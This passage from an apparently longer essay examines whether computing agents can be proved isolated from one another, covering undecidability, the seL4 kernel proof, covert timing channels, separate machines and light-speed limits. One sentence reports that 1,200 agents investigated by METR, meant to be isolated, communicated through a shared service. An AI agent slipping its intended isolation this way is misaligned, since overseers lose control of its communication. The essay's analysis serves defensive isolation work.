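A person could easily miss such chains because their number grows quickly as components are added. If every pair of components could interact in both ways, and no component appeared twice in a chain, a system of four components would have 26 chains from A to B, and a system of ten would have about 34 million. Real systems have far fewer connections, but this growth shows why Jaskolka uses a software tool.

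Jaskolka also measures how easily a compromised component could exploit each implicit interaction, so designers can start with the easiest to exploit. The method finds routes that the description allows but designers didn't intend. It can't find a route through something the description leaves out, such as a shared cache.

### What undecidability rules out

Some general theorems seem to make proofs of isolation hopeless. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

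No test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it leaks B's secret. Suppose a program P has no access to the secret, and consider the program "run P, then print the secret". This combined program leaks the secret exactly when P finishes. A perfect test for leaks would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

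The theorem allows tests that sometimes return "not proved". For example, a test could reject every program that contains an instruction to print the secret. It would wrongly reject the program above whenever P runs forever, but it would never approve a program that leaks the secret this way.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof for one particular program, especially one designed to be provable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel keeps the programs in its partitions apart whatever they do, so it doesn't have to predict their behavior, which would be impossible in general. Programs isolated this way lose some abilities. For example, a device can't interrupt a program, so the program has to keep checking the device.

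Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a procedure could check them all. Doing so is impractical, because even 64 kilobytes of memory can hold 2<sup>524,288</sup> different contents.

### Separate machines, slow leaks and distance

Giving each agent its own computer is a much easier way to prevent many kinds of interference. Separate computers share no cache, memory chips or kernel, so agent A can't time agent B's use of a cache or flip bits in B's memory with Rowhammer. The computers may still share a network, a power supply and the air in the room. Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The 1,200 agents that METR investigated were supposed to be isolated but communicated through a shared service.

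Designers can also accept a leak and limit its speed. Murray and colleagues thought this was the best anyone could do about timing leaks on ordinary hardware. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes, while a one-terabyte neural network would take about 250,000 years. The channel would have to be slower than one bit every 34 hours to keep the whole key from leaking within a year.

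Distance weakens physical signals, and for short periods it can block them completely. Light takes 10 microseconds to travel three kilometres. If two computers are that far apart and both must choose a move within 5 microseconds of a common start, nothing either does after the start can affect the other's choice. This holds for every physical route, including ones that nobody has discovered, as long as nothing travels faster than light. Distance doesn't prevent tampering before the start, and few useful interactions are this short.

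### Which version of the claim survives

Embedded agents can sometimes rule out interference. The agents three kilometres apart can do so for a few microseconds, and agents in seL4's partitions can do so for everything in the kernel's model.

The evidence better supports the claim that isolation has significant drawbacks, although resetting the processor reduces performance by only about 1 percent on the one complex core tested. The larger drawbacks are the years of proof, the features that programs lose and the slower communication between partitions. Better tools could shorten the proof work, but the lost features and slower communication are likely to remain because they result from sharing less.

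A guarantee of isolation always depends on a model of the hardware. More proof can change which model it depends on, but can't remove the dependence. The company PlanV is working on a proof that the circuits for the fence.t instruction implement it correctly. If PlanV succeeds, users will no longer have to trust the instruction, but they will still have to trust that the chip behaves like its circuit design. Thompson's evolved circuit did not behave like its design, because it depended on cells that had no connection to its output in the diagram.

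Such a guarantee is still useful. Murray and colleagues point out that an evaluator can concentrate on checking its assumptions, which is much easier than examining the whole system for leaks. But someone has to check them again whenever the hardware changes. A new processor with another hidden predictor could reopen a timing leak even if the kernel stayed the same. In 2024 the seL4 project had verified 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations.
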